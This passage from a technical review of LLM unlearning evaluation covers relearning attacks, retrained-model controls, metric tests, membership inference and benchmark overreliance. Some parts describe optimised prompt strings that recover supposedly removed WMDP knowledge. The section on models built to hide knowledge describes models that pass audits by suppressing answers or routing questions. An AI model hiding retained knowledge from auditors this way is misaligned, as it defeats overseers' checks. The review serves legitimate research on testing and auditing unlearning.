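Newer methods resist this test much better than those of 2024. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, split the facts as Deeb and Roger did and compared several methods on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The original eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model scored 57.6%.

| Method | After unlearning | After training on the other facts | General knowledge (MMLU) |
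|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

MLP Breaking trains parts of the network to produce outputs unrelated to the original ones. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) introduced CIR, which removes from each update the patterns common to many texts, so that unlearning acts on what is specific to the forgotten facts. Xiao and colleagues' own method, MCU, applies a similar idea to the quantity that unlearning minimises. Accuracy corrected for guessing was about 43% for the original model and about 9% for the last model in the table, whose general knowledge score was almost the same as the original's 65.1%.

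Xiao and colleagues explain the difference by looking at the directions in which the model's activations vary. A few directions account for most of the variation, and many texts share them. Older methods mainly change those directions, and further training quickly changes them back. In a simplified theoretical model, the share of a change that $t$ steps of training reverse is roughly

$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma^2 t},$$

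where $\sigma^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a positive constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance would therefore take a hundred times as many steps to recover to the same degree.

In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) reached a similar diagnosis. Their method also avoids the directions that vary most, and they tested it on three models and five sets of knowledge or behaviour. They measured how far the probability of the forgotten answers stayed below its original level after further training. This drop was 4 to 40 times larger than with older methods that had disrupted the model equally. A ratio like this can be large because the older methods' drop was almost zero, so it is better evidence of how the methods rank than of how much knowledge remains. An attacker who knew how the method worked did no better than one who used ordinary fine-tuning. Sondej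 and colleagues avoided TOFU and MUSE because of Deeb and Roger's warning about fine-tuned facts.

Two other approaches look promising. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trains a second model to imitate an unlearned one and finds that the copy relearns much more slowly. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) retrains an unlearned model on two of five forgotten topics. After 200 steps of retraining, the model answers 3 of 60 questions about the other three topics, and after 1,000 steps it answers 9. The increase is small and could come from recovered knowledge or better guesses.

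### Tests that teach

Feng and colleagues argue that many of these tests can't distinguish recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge. They demonstrated the problem using Phi-1.5, a language model released before TOFU existed, which therefore could not have been trained on facts about TOFU's invented authors. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about these authors and trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them, which significantly raised its accuracy on others that were not used in the training.

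The authors in the questions are fictional and unrelated, so learning about one should not reveal anything about another. Feng and colleagues conclude that the questions share patterns that help a model choose the right option without knowing the facts. If an unlearned model improved after the same training, a researcher might wrongly report that the knowledge had returned. Each author has ten questions, so the finding depends on keeping all ten on the same side of the split. Feng and colleagues say the questions are about distinct people but don't explain how they split the questions.

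A prompt can also bring information into the model. In Łucki and colleagues' experiments, a computer search found a string of 100 tokens that, placed before each question, raised an unlearned model's accuracy on about 1,300 WMDP questions to almost 55%. Feng and colleagues estimated how much information the correct answers represent. Choosing one of four options takes 2 bits, so they need

$$1300\times\log_2 4\times 0.55\approx 1430\text{ bits}.$$

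The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so the string can carry

$$100\times\log_2 32000\approx 1500\text{ bits}.$$

In principle, the string could therefore contain the measured answers, but this estimate gives only its capacity, not how much it contained. The search used fewer than ten questions, whose correct options amount to less than 20 bits, so it had little direct access to the other answers. However, it also compared the unlearned model's activations with those of the original model, which could answer many of the other questions, so some knowledge could have entered the string that way.

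To test the idea, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised them, then used that model to search for a helpful string. Adding the string before the same questions raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They interpret the gain as knowledge carried by the string. The string might instead have helped the ordinary model use knowledge it already had, since that model had not undergone unlearning. Either way, a higher score after adding an optimised prompt does not show that unlearning failed.

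Feng and colleagues propose two principles for future tests. One, minimal information injection, is that a test should add as little information to the model as possible. They suggest that researchers state an upper limit on the added information, called an injection budget, although they admit that nobody has a precise way to measure it.

Their second principle, downstream task awareness, means that a test should reflect how people will use the model. With the string, Łucki and colleagues' unlearned model scored 53.9% when it picked an option letter, but only 26.3% when Feng and colleagues judged its written answers. The second figure matters more to someone worried about the model writing instructions for a weapon. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for several formats.

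Their critique applies most to relearning tests and optimised prompts. Rounding a model's parameters introduces no text, and neither does sampling more answers, though sampling gives the model more chances to guess. Deeb and Roger anticipated the problem and so required independent facts, but independence is difficult to guarantee for real knowledge. For example, two questions about computer security can share a hint even after someone removes the obvious overlaps.

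### The same treatment for a model that never saw the data

The most informative control is to put a model retrained without the removed data through exactly the same test as the unlearned model. The retrained model's final score includes anything it learned during the test and any lucky guesses. If the unlearned model scores much higher, the difference probably comes from knowledge it had kept.

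Deeb and Roger ran a version of this control on the random birthdays. After training on other birthdays, a model that had never learned them scored at most 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. In their other experiment, the model that was hiding birthdays reached 83%. The test itself could account for only a few points of that score.

Comparing against a retrained model matters even when the extra training seems unlikely to teach the forgotten facts. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studied a simpler kind of model that stores a network of facts, and gave the same extra training to unlearned and retrained versions. The retrained model's score rose by 0.022 to 0.041, and it still rose by 0.011 to 0.015 when the extra training contained only facts that no model had seen before. Without the retrained model, someone could have counted a similar increase in the unlearned model as recovery.

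Interpreting the speed of relearning also requires a control. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compared a model unlearned by RMU with one trained on text strictly filtered to remove the target subject. The RMU model needed 50 steps of further training on the subject to match a model trained on unfiltered text, while the filtered model needed 350. If both had needed 50, the result would have shown only that the subject is easy to learn. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), models of 1.8 billion parameters needed 13 times as much training text to catch up after the most effective kind of filtering as after RMU. The gap grew with model size, so a test on a small model may make RMU look more robust than it would be in a large one.

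When no retrained model exists, a tester can use a model that predates the facts, as Feng and colleagues did. A tester can also add newly invented facts of the same kind to the test questions but not to the training data. The model has no memory of these facts, so any improvement on them must come from guessing or from patterns it learned from the test.

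## Testing whether the metrics detect knowledge

A low score after unlearning should mean that the model lacks the knowledge it was meant to forget. Researchers can check this by applying a metric to models they trained themselves, since they know which ones learned the facts, but few have done so. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) notes that little research has examined the ways common metrics such as answer probability and word overlap can fail.

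### Sixty models with a known history

Dorna and colleagues tested twelve metrics on 60 versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. In TOFU's largest task, a model must forget 20 of 200 authors and retain the other 180. All 60 versions learned about the 180. Thirty also learned about the 20, either from the original question-answer pairs, from pairs with reworded answers or from biographies. The remaining 30 never saw those facts. Some of them had no further training, some trained on the same questions with wrong answers, and some trained on biographies of celebrities. Without this variety, a metric could succeed by detecting something irrelevant, such as whether a model had practised answering questions about the 20 authors.

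A metric is faithful if it gives higher scores to the models that learned the facts. To use it as a test, an evaluator picks a cutoff and treats every model that scores above it as having the knowledge. A lower cutoff catches more of the models that learned the facts but also flags more of those that didn't. The ROC curve plots the share caught against the share wrongly flagged, for every possible cutoff. The area under this curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen model with the facts scores higher than a randomly chosen model without them. The area is 1 for a perfect metric and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance.

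With 30 models in each group, there are 900 pairs containing one model from each. ROUGE gives credit for word overlap with the correct answer even if the fact is wrong. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.79, so it put about 711 pairs in the right order and 189 in the wrong order.

### Compression and relearning

None of these 60 models had undergone unlearning, so the test could not show whether a metric detects knowledge that unlearning has hidden. Dorna and colleagues therefore used eight unlearning methods to produce about 400 more models. For each metric, they kept the models that had lost no more than 20% of their general usefulness and appeared to have forgotten the facts because they scored below the metric's best cutoff. They then checked whether these models had in fact forgotten them.

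One check was to compress the models to 4 bits per parameter, which adds no information about the authors. The robustness score for compression is

$$Q=\min\left(\frac{\text{score before compression}}{\text{score after compression}},\,1\right).$$

If a model's score doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, $Q$ is 0.5, and the earlier low score had probably missed some knowledge. The other check was to train both the unlearned and the retrained models once through all 400 forget-set questions. Its score is

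$$R=\min\left(\frac{\text{rise in the retrained model's score}}{\text{rise in the unlearned model's score}},\,1\right).$$

If the unlearned model's score rises by 0.4 and the retrained model's by 0.2, $R$ is 0.5. The retrained model is the control, because this training teaches both models the answers.

The overall score is a harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness, which is itself the harmonic mean of the two robustness scores. These are the results:

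| Metric | What it measures | Faithfulness | Compression | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | How little of an answer the model needs to complete the rest | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | Share of tokens that are the model's top guess | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | Preference for right answers over wrong ones | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
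| Paraphrased probability | Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | Word overlap, using paraphrases | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Probability | Probability of the original answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ZLib | Membership inference from loss, adjusted for how compressible the text is | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE | Word overlap with the original answer | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
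| Jailbreak ROUGE | Word overlap after a prompt that encourages an answer | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Min-K% | Membership inference from the least likely tokens | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| LOSS | Membership inference from loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Min-K%++ | A refinement of Min-K% | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength did best overall. A model that needs the first five tokens of a 20-token answer to complete it correctly has an extraction strength of $1-5/20=0.75$. A version of the truth ratio that rises with knowledge was the most faithful metric, but it did poorly under relearning. ROUGE's score of 0.48 under relearning means that many models with low ROUGE scores regained the answers faster than a retrained model learned them.

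The robustness scores are harder to interpret than the faithfulness scores. A metric that gave every model the same score would be perfectly robust but useless, which is why Dorna and colleagues combine robustness with faithfulness. Paraphrased probability had by far the highest relearning score but was also the least faithful metric, so its high score may reflect a weak response to knowledge. Each metric also determines which models enter its own robustness test, so the twelve metrics were not tested on the same set of models. The results come from one small model on one benchmark, where the model learned the facts by fine-tuning.

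*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test of 13 metrics on a seven-billion-parameter model that handles both images and text, and the ranking was different. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, came first with 0.950 overall, and a version of ROUGE came second with 0.921. ROUGE's relearning score was 0.964, twice its score in the text-only test. Min-K%++ came last again, with 0.493. The test did not include extraction strength.

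Their results also include metrics that are robust but uninformative. Accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions scored 0.986 for robustness but only 0.626 for faithfulness, not far above chance. Classification accuracy scored 0.954 for robustness and 0.604 for faithfulness. A metric that worked well in one of these studies therefore needs to be tested again before anyone relies on it for another model or task.

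### Close to the retrained model, but only in familiar words

Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one can also mislead if the comparison uses the wrong questions. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, tested this with nine small open models and five random seeds each, 45 combinations in all. For each combination, they trained the model on four invented facts to forget and four to keep, mixed with text from Wikipedia. They then trained a reference model on the same sequence without the four facts to forget. The facts to keep rule out the trivial solution of going back to the model saved before this training.

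They produced 820 unlearned candidates from the 45 original models, using gradient ascent, NPO and several other methods. They first judged the candidates by how closely each one's predictions matched the retrained model's on the phrasings used in training and unlearning. They then took the candidates that looked adequate and tested them on new phrasings of the same facts.

The results are in nats, the unit of loss when loss is the negative natural logarithm of a probability. An answer whose loss is one nat lower is $e$ times, or about 2.7 times, as likely. On the new phrasings, the candidates' loss on the forgotten facts averaged 2.82 nats below the level for facts they had never learned, which makes the answers about 17 times as likely ($e^{2.82}\approx 17$). The 95% confidence interval is 2.48 to 3.16 nats, or about 12 to 24 times as likely.

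This is strong evidence of remaining knowledge, because the facts were invented and the reference model's training was known. It shows that a paper can include a retrained model and still overestimate forgetting. This seems to happen because some methods mainly affect the sentences they train on. Between 77% and 87% of the candidates from gradient ascent, NPO and a similar method still showed knowledge of the facts they were meant to forget when those facts were phrased differently. Methods that edited the parameters more directly made the model forget the facts across phrasings, but they also damaged its knowledge of facts it should have kept.

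### A certificate that retraining fails

Yang and Yeung also designed a certificate for cases where no retrained model is available. A candidate had to meet three conditions:

- A statistical test finds no sign that it remembers the forgotten facts.
- Its loss on the facts to keep is at most 0.5 nats.
- After it relearns the forgotten facts, its predictions on other text differ from the original model's by at most 0.5 nats.

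The last condition is meant to detect lasting damage, because a model that lost only the four facts should return to its original state once it relearns them.

Only 3 of the 820 candidates passed. Yang and Yeung then applied the certificate to the 45 retrained models, which are correct by definition, and only 1 passed. The low pass rate among the candidates therefore doesn't show that almost every unlearning method fails. Of the retrained models, 43 met the first condition, 11 met the loss limit and 7 met the relearning condition.

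The thresholds were too strict. Even the original models, which had learned the facts to keep and had not been through unlearning, met the loss limit in only 4 cases, and their median loss was 1.20 nats. When they trained on the forgotten facts again, 31 of them drifted more than 0.5 nats from their earlier predictions, although they already knew those facts. Any fixed threshold for unlearning should get the same check, because if a retrained model fails it, a candidate's failure is weak evidence that its unlearning failed.

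### Two retrainings are not the same

The formal definition of unlearning compares distributions of models, but benchmarks usually compare the unlearned model with a single retrained model. Yang and Yeung measured how much this matters by repeating the retraining three times for one combination in each of five model families. The runs differed because computers don't always round numbers the same way during training.

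For 90% of the facts, the losses of two retrained models differed by no more than a threshold that ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across the families, with a median of 0.93. A difference of 0.93 nats means that one correctly retrained model gives an answer about 2.5 times the probability that another does. In Qwen, the noisiest family, the factor is about 19. A gap of one nat between an unlearned model and a single retrained model may therefore reflect only the variation between retrained models. The average of 2.82 nats in the earlier test is more convincing because it covers many candidates and facts and points consistently towards remaining knowledge.

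Yang and Yeung then replaced the fixed limits with ones based on the retrained model's own results, allowing each family as much deviation as its retrainings showed. Under these limits, 38 candidates passed, in 15 of the 45 combinations. On new phrasings, the best of these were on average 0.80 nats from the retrained model, while the candidates that looked best on familiar phrasings in the same 15 combinations were 5.17 nats away. Yang and Yeung caution that this comparison favors their method, which selects for closeness on new phrasings.

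A noisier reference also makes the revised test easier to pass. Of the 38 candidates that passed, 29 came from the Qwen family. When Yang and Yeung applied the smallest tolerance to every family, only 4 candidates passed. They based each tolerance on just three retrainings, so the tolerances are uncertain.

### How many facts a test needs

The certificate's statistical test compares the facts the candidate model was meant to forget with invented facts of the same kind that no model ever learned. For each fact, it subtracts the loss of the base model, which had learned none of them, from the candidate's loss. It then ranks all the facts by this difference. If the candidate has forgotten the target facts, they should be scattered among the comparison facts. If it still remembers them, they should cluster at the low end.

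With four forgotten facts and four comparison facts, the number of ways to arrange the two groups in a ranking is

$$\binom{8}{4}=70.$$

If the candidate has forgotten everything, each arrangement is equally likely. The strongest possible evidence of memory is the arrangement with all four forgotten facts at the bottom, which has a probability of 1/70, or about 0.014. This would meet the usual threshold of 0.05 if there were only one candidate to test.

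But some combinations had 20 candidates, and with that many tests a few would probably fail by chance. The standard correction requires the most significant result to have a probability of at most 0.05/20, or 1/400. With only 70 arrangements, the probability can't be lower than 1/70. Even a candidate that recited all four facts perfectly would therefore pass, and all 820 candidates passed.

In general, with $m$ forgotten facts, $n$ comparison facts, $K$ candidates and a threshold of $\alpha$, the test can reject a candidate only if

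$$\binom{m+n}{m}\ge\frac{K}{\alpha}.$$

With 16 comparison facts instead of four, the number of arrangements rises to $\binom{20}{4}=4{,}845$, above the 400 needed. The test then rejected 498 of the 820 candidates. Eight comparison facts would have been just enough, with 495 arrangements. Adding comparison facts takes little work because the models only have to be tested on them, while adding forgotten facts would change the training.

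Meeting the bound makes a rejection possible but not likely, so a candidate that retains a little knowledge may still pass. Of the 322 candidates that passed with 16 comparison facts, only 28% also passed an equivalence test for being within 0.93 nats of the never-learned level.

The comparison facts also have to be as hard to guess as the forgotten ones. Yang and Yeung ran the test on TOFU with 40 facts of each kind, more than enough to meet the bound, and it rejected every candidate. TOFU's answers are partly predictable from their style, so the retrained model's loss on the forgotten questions was only about 0.5 to 2 nats, while it was about 8 on the newly written comparison questions. Correct unlearning would not close that gap, so newly invented facts are a poor substitute for a retrained model when the forgotten facts are easier to guess.

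Yang and Yeung prove a general version of this point under strong assumptions. Suppose two situations look identical to a tester who has no retrained model, but the forgotten facts can be inferred from the retained data in only one of them. The right amount of forgetting then differs. Any fixed rule would choose the same candidate in both situations, but their assumptions ensure that no candidate is right for both.

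### Models built to hide knowledge

Better questions and more comparison facts cannot rule out deliberate deception. Suppose an auditor asks a model 1,000 questions and records its answers and their probabilities. Someone could build a model that responds exactly like a retrained model to those questions and like the original model to everything else. The auditor's records would be identical for the built model and the retrained one, so the auditor could not use them to tell the two apart. A longer list would have the same problem, because any finite list leaves some questions out.

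Yang and Yeung use this kind of reasoning to argue that, without assumptions about the model, finitely many queries cannot certify unlearning. They present this as an argument, not a separate theorem. It applies to auditors who have no retrained model and can only query the model under test. They leave open whether an auditor could do better by inspecting the parameters, knowing how the developer trained the model, or choosing questions at random or in response to earlier answers.

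Yang and Yeung also built models that hide knowledge and ran their tests on them. One model kept all its knowledge but subtracted 10 from its internal score for each token of the forgotten answers, which lowers the odds of such a token by a factor of about 22,000. The ranking test, which checks only for too little forgetting, accepted this model in 28 of 45 cases. The query-based tests combined still accepted it in 12. In those 12 cases, the fixed penalty happened to bring the loss close to the retrained model's, so someone who adjusted the penalty for each model might succeed more often. They expect relearning to expose this trick, because the model still has the knowledge.

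Another model passed any question that named a forgotten subject to the base model and all other questions to the original model. Rephrasing is less likely to expose this, because a model that never learned the facts answers every question about the subject. The ranking test still rejected it in 35 of 45 cases. Questions about the comparison facts went to the original model, and training had slightly shifted that model's predictions even on facts it had never seen. This shift produced a difference between the two groups.

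All the models in the 45 combinations had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and each had only four facts to forget. Yang and Yeung kept them small because every combination needed its own retrained model. The counting bound and the argument about finite queries don't depend on model size, but the measured gaps and pass rates might differ in larger models.

### Privacy averages and individual people

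Membership inference metrics were among the most faithful in the tests by Dorna and colleagues, but telling two groups of models apart does not show that every person's data is safe. Most membership inference tests apply one rule to all examples, such as treating any text with a loss below some cutoff as training data. This can hide serious leaks, because some texts are harder to predict than others.

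Suppose one text has a loss of 1.0 in models that never saw it and 0.8 in models that learned and then unlearned it. For a more unusual text, the figures are 3.0 and 2.8. A test with a single cutoff of 2 always labels the first text a member and the second a non-member, so it is right half the time. With separate cutoffs of 0.9 and 2.9, the test would always be right if the losses didn't vary between models.

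Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, built an attack with a rule tailored to each example. They trained many models that learned and then unlearned the example, and many that never saw it. They fitted a bell curve to each group's results on the example, then checked which curve better fit the result from the model under attack. In experiments with small image classifiers, they produced 10,240 unlearned models.

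The best single-rule attack was right less than 55% of the time against the two strongest unlearning methods, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The tailored attack's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. If the single-rule attack were right 54% of the time, the tailored one would be right 58% to 62% of the time. The unlearning methods ranked in a similar order under both attacks, so a single-rule attack may be enough to compare methods even if it understates the risk.

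Hayes and colleagues also tested the language model PaLM 2. They fine-tuned it on ordinary prompts and 300 examples to be forgotten, including invented private details such as salaries, then tried to remove those examples with gradient ascent and with further training on the retained data. With the second method, the tailored attack's accuracy stayed above 80% for everything except random strings. For those strings, the attack was least successful after two passes of unlearning. By the tenth pass, it was as successful as before unlearning, because the strings had become unusually unlikely. Different examples therefore need different amounts of unlearning, but most methods stop at the same point for all of them.

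The result of a test can also depend on chance. Hayes and colleagues unlearned the same image in 100 models that differed only in the order of their training data. The attack detected that the image had been unlearned in 90 of the models and failed to do so in the other 10. A company that tested only one of those 10 would have wrongly concluded that its method protected the image.

Unlearning can also weaken privacy for people who did not ask to have their data removed. For one method, the attack became more successful on nearly 70% of the retained images after unlearning, probably because the method trains on them again. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that many of an image classifier's retained examples became less private. A privacy score computed only on the forget set would not measure this effect.

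### Random forget sets miss rare data

The choice of what to forget affects the result too. Researchers usually draw the forget set at random, so it contains mostly typical examples. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with emails from the energy company Enron. Houston's area code, 713, appears 135,307 times in them, while Allentown's, 484, appears once, so a random sample would almost never include it.

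They replaced the area codes in a random forget set with 484, a rare code, and left the rest of each email unchanged, so any difference in leakage had to come from the area code. They then applied MUSE's privacy formula, in a form where positive values mean too little forgetting. In GPT-2 after gradient ascent, leakage measured with the Min-K% test was 0.151 for the original emails and 0.242 for those with the rare code. Across two models, three datasets, six unlearning methods and three membership tests, leakage was at least 20% higher for rare data in most cases.

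Most of this gap existed before unlearning. The same two figures for GPT-2 were then 0.300 and 0.447, so the model had already memorised the rare data more strongly. There were exceptions, such as a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in which gradient ascent made the forgotten emails look unnaturally unfamiliar, and this effect was weaker for the rare codes. The main criticism still holds, because a person with unusual data cannot rely on a leakage score from a random sample. Wei and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result from random, altered and naturally rare examples.

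*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes both criticisms. It argues that tests should judge each example separately and deliberately include vulnerable ones, and finds that random samples understate leakage. *SMI* (2026) covers statistical membership inference for auditing unlearned models, and *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) covers membership inference beyond the forget set.

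The main obstacle to tailored attacks on large language models is still the amount of computation they require. Hayes and colleagues could attack PaLM 2 only because their fine-tuning dataset was small, and they still used just ten models of each kind to fit the curves. Privacy metrics that require less computation usually still need a retrained model for comparison. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) points out that a developer who had such a model would not need unlearning.

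## Weighing many papers that rely on the same benchmarks

By 2026, dozens of papers had tested unlearning methods on the same few benchmarks, and many claimed success based only on those results. The number of such papers is poor evidence that unlearning works, because a weakness in a benchmark affects every paper that relies on it.

### How concentrated the testing is

Thaker and colleagues examined the 72 papers from 2024 in *Awesome LLM Unlearning*, a public reading list. They found that 82% tested methods with separate forget and retain questions. Almost half used at least one of five benchmarks: TOFU, WMDP, Who's Harry Potter, PKU-SafeRLHF and TDEC, a set of 20,000 easily extracted passages from a public training corpus. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31% of the papers. Papers that used any of the five received over 80% of the citations.

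Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that the list may reflect its curators' choices. They consulted it in September 2024, so it misses papers from the end of that year. The citation figure may also exaggerate the concentration. TOFU and WMDP both appeared in early 2024, and if the list includes the papers that introduced them, almost everyone who used the benchmarks would have cited those papers.

An October 2025 survey by Qiu and colleagues shows a similar pattern. It lists 18 unlearning benchmarks and the papers that used each one, with 31 papers for TOFU, 17 for WMDP, 10 for MUSE, 9 for Who's Harry Potter and none for eight of the benchmarks. Of the 49 different papers listed, 41 used TOFU, WMDP or both. This share is not comparable with the earlier 31%, because the list leaves out papers that tested only on other data. Still, the counts suggest that publishing more benchmarks has not spread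 the testing much. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) still describes TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the three dominant benchmarks, but gives no count.

### Why ten passes can add little to one

How much a good score should change a reader's mind depends on how often a model would get that score without having forgotten anything. Suppose a method either removes the data's influence or merely suppresses the answers. A pass changes the odds of removal as follows:

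$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{\Pr[\text{pass}\mid\text{removal}]}{\Pr[\text{pass}\mid\text{suppression}]}.$$

If a benchmark passes 95% of models with true removal and 80% of models with mere suppression, a pass multiplies the odds of removal by $0.95/0.80$, or about 1.19. That raises a 50% probability of removal to only 54%. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured them for the popular benchmarks. But a high pass rate for suppression is plausible, because Thaker and colleagues' simple name filter blocked nearly every forget-set question in TOFU.

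If ten papers tested the same method in ten independent ways, each with these rates, ten passes would multiply the odds by $1.1875^{10}$, or about 5.6. But papers that use the same benchmark are not independent. Suppose that 75% of suppressing methods always pass because all the benchmark's questions use familiar wording. The other 25% pass a fifth of the time by luck, for a total pass rate of 80%. Repeating the test will eventually expose the methods that passed by luck, but not those that always pass. If 95% of methods with true removal pass every time, no number of repetitions can multiply the odds by more than $0.95/0.75$, or about 1.27.

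| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Probability of removal, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 1.19 | 54% |
| Ten independent passes | 5.6 | 85% |
| Ten passes with the shared flaw | 1.27 | 56% |
| One pass on a test that only 10% of suppressed models pass | 9.5 | 90% |
| One failure on the original benchmark | 0.25 | 20% |

One pass on the stricter test is stronger evidence of unlearning than ten independent passes on the lenient one. If ten papers each report a pass on the lenient test for a different method, the evidence for any one method remains weak, because each pass multiplies the odds that its own method worked by only 1.19.

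Many papers share a starting model as well as the benchmark questions, and that model came from one particular training run. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) tested how much the training run could matter on TOFU's two-author task. It fine-tuned one-billion-parameter Llama models with five different random seeds and applied each unlearning method to all of them. For some methods, including gradient ascent, the scores for forgetting and for usefulness varied across almost the entire possible range. If several papers report similar results from the same starting model, the agreement may therefore be due to chance effects of that model's training run.

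### How a measure drifts from its purpose

Yoon and colleagues describe a feedback loop. Once a benchmark rewards a model for failing to give the reference answer, methods that block answers have an advantage, and "better unlearning" comes to mean more reliable blocking. This can happen without bad faith, through a series of small departures from what the benchmarks' designers intended.

Researchers have ignored warnings from the designers of benchmarks. Li and colleagues, who designed WMDP, wrote that testing on it alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning". Thaker and colleagues nevertheless found four papers that tested unlearning only on WMDP, and many more that added only one or two other benchmarks with similar warnings. One of the four studied how human attackers get past a model's defenses, and using WMDP to expose a weakness in this way is legitimate. Thaker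 and colleagues also fault the warnings for being vague about what a reader can conclude from a good score.

*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) measures forgetting on TOFU without using the retrained model that TOFU supplies. Its score, Forget Efficacy, combines low overlap with the right answer, low probability of the right answer, little agreement with its meaning, varied wording and a term based on the truth ratio. The paper gives the truth-ratio term as $1-\min(\mathrm{TR},1/\mathrm{TR})$, which is zero for a model with no preference between right and wrong answers. This may be a misprint, because it would penalise a model for not knowing the answer.

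Even papers that include a retrained model sometimes treat it as a baseline to beat. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) lists as a strength that its method "can outperform retrained models in forgetting" on MUSE. If the aim is to match the retrained model, outperforming it is an error. The paper partly accounts for this by also reporting privacy leakage, where zero is best, and noting slight over-unlearning in one result. Lizzo and Heck describe TOFU's forget quality as a comparison with the original model, but by that description a model that had forgotten nothing would get a perfect score.

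Researchers also choose settings using the same test on which they report results. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) searched over settings for every method it compared on WMDP. Among models that kept at least 95% of their original usefulness, it chose the one with the best unlearning performance. It appears to have used the same questions to choose the settings and to calculate the reported scores. Tuning every method this way makes the comparison fairer, but it probably makes all the scores too optimistic.

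A search of this kind can make even a strict test nearly uninformative. Suppose a suppressed model has a 10% chance of passing, and a researcher tries 27 settings and reports the best. If the settings succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.9^{27}$, or about 94%. A pass would then multiply the odds of removal by at most 1.06 instead of 9.5. In practice, different settings of one method tend to succeed or fail together, so the search would weaken the evidence less than this.

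A benchmark that skips the search for good settings and uses the same ones for every method may just favour the methods those settings suit. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, found that methods work best under very different settings.

Dorna and colleagues defend tuning on the forget set because on TOFU and MUSE a developer is supposed to erase exactly that material. This is a good argument when the forget set is the whole target, but not for WMDP, whose questions are only a sample of a much larger subject. Even on TOFU, a method can fit the wording of the questions, so they tested with paraphrases. They also advise against tuning on measures that need a retrained model, since a real developer wouldn't have one. They leave open whether the measures used for tuning should differ from those used for the final comparison.

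*ShadowBench* (2026) shows that selecting models by the usual measures can miss leaks. It kept only models that no longer gave the target's name when asked directly and could still write normally, then chose those for which the forgotten text was least predictable. It still found leaks in the chosen models with other tests.

Training a model on the audit measure itself is the extreme case, as with GapWiden, which widens the gap between the original and unlearned models' predictions. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) studied this danger by training models to suppress the signal that its own audit measures.

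The last problem is missing results. Fan and colleagues list the tests that researchers had run on twelve well-known methods. Only three methods had been tested for forgetting with both multiple-choice questions and free answers, and four had not been tested for robustness to either further training or unusual prompts. The listed tests of NPO, for example, covered only free answers on TOFU.

Dorna and colleagues suggest that gaps in the table may arise because adapting a method to another benchmark's software takes a lot of work, so a gap does not prove that anyone hid a bad result. Either way, readers see how a method does on the tests it was designed for, but not on others it might fail.

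### Which method is best

Dorna and colleagues built OpenUnlearning partly to fill these gaps. They compared eight methods on TOFU's largest task with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, tuning each method's settings over 27 trials. They scored the results on forgetting, privacy and usefulness. The forgetting score combines four measures of how little a model retains about the forgotten authors. The privacy score is based on how closely the results of four membership inference tests match those for the retrained model. The usefulness score combines general performance with whether the model's text about the forgotten authors is still fluent.

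The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. SimNPO ranked first. Dorna and colleagues then repeated the ranking without the privacy score:

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Overall | Overall without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
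| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.87 |

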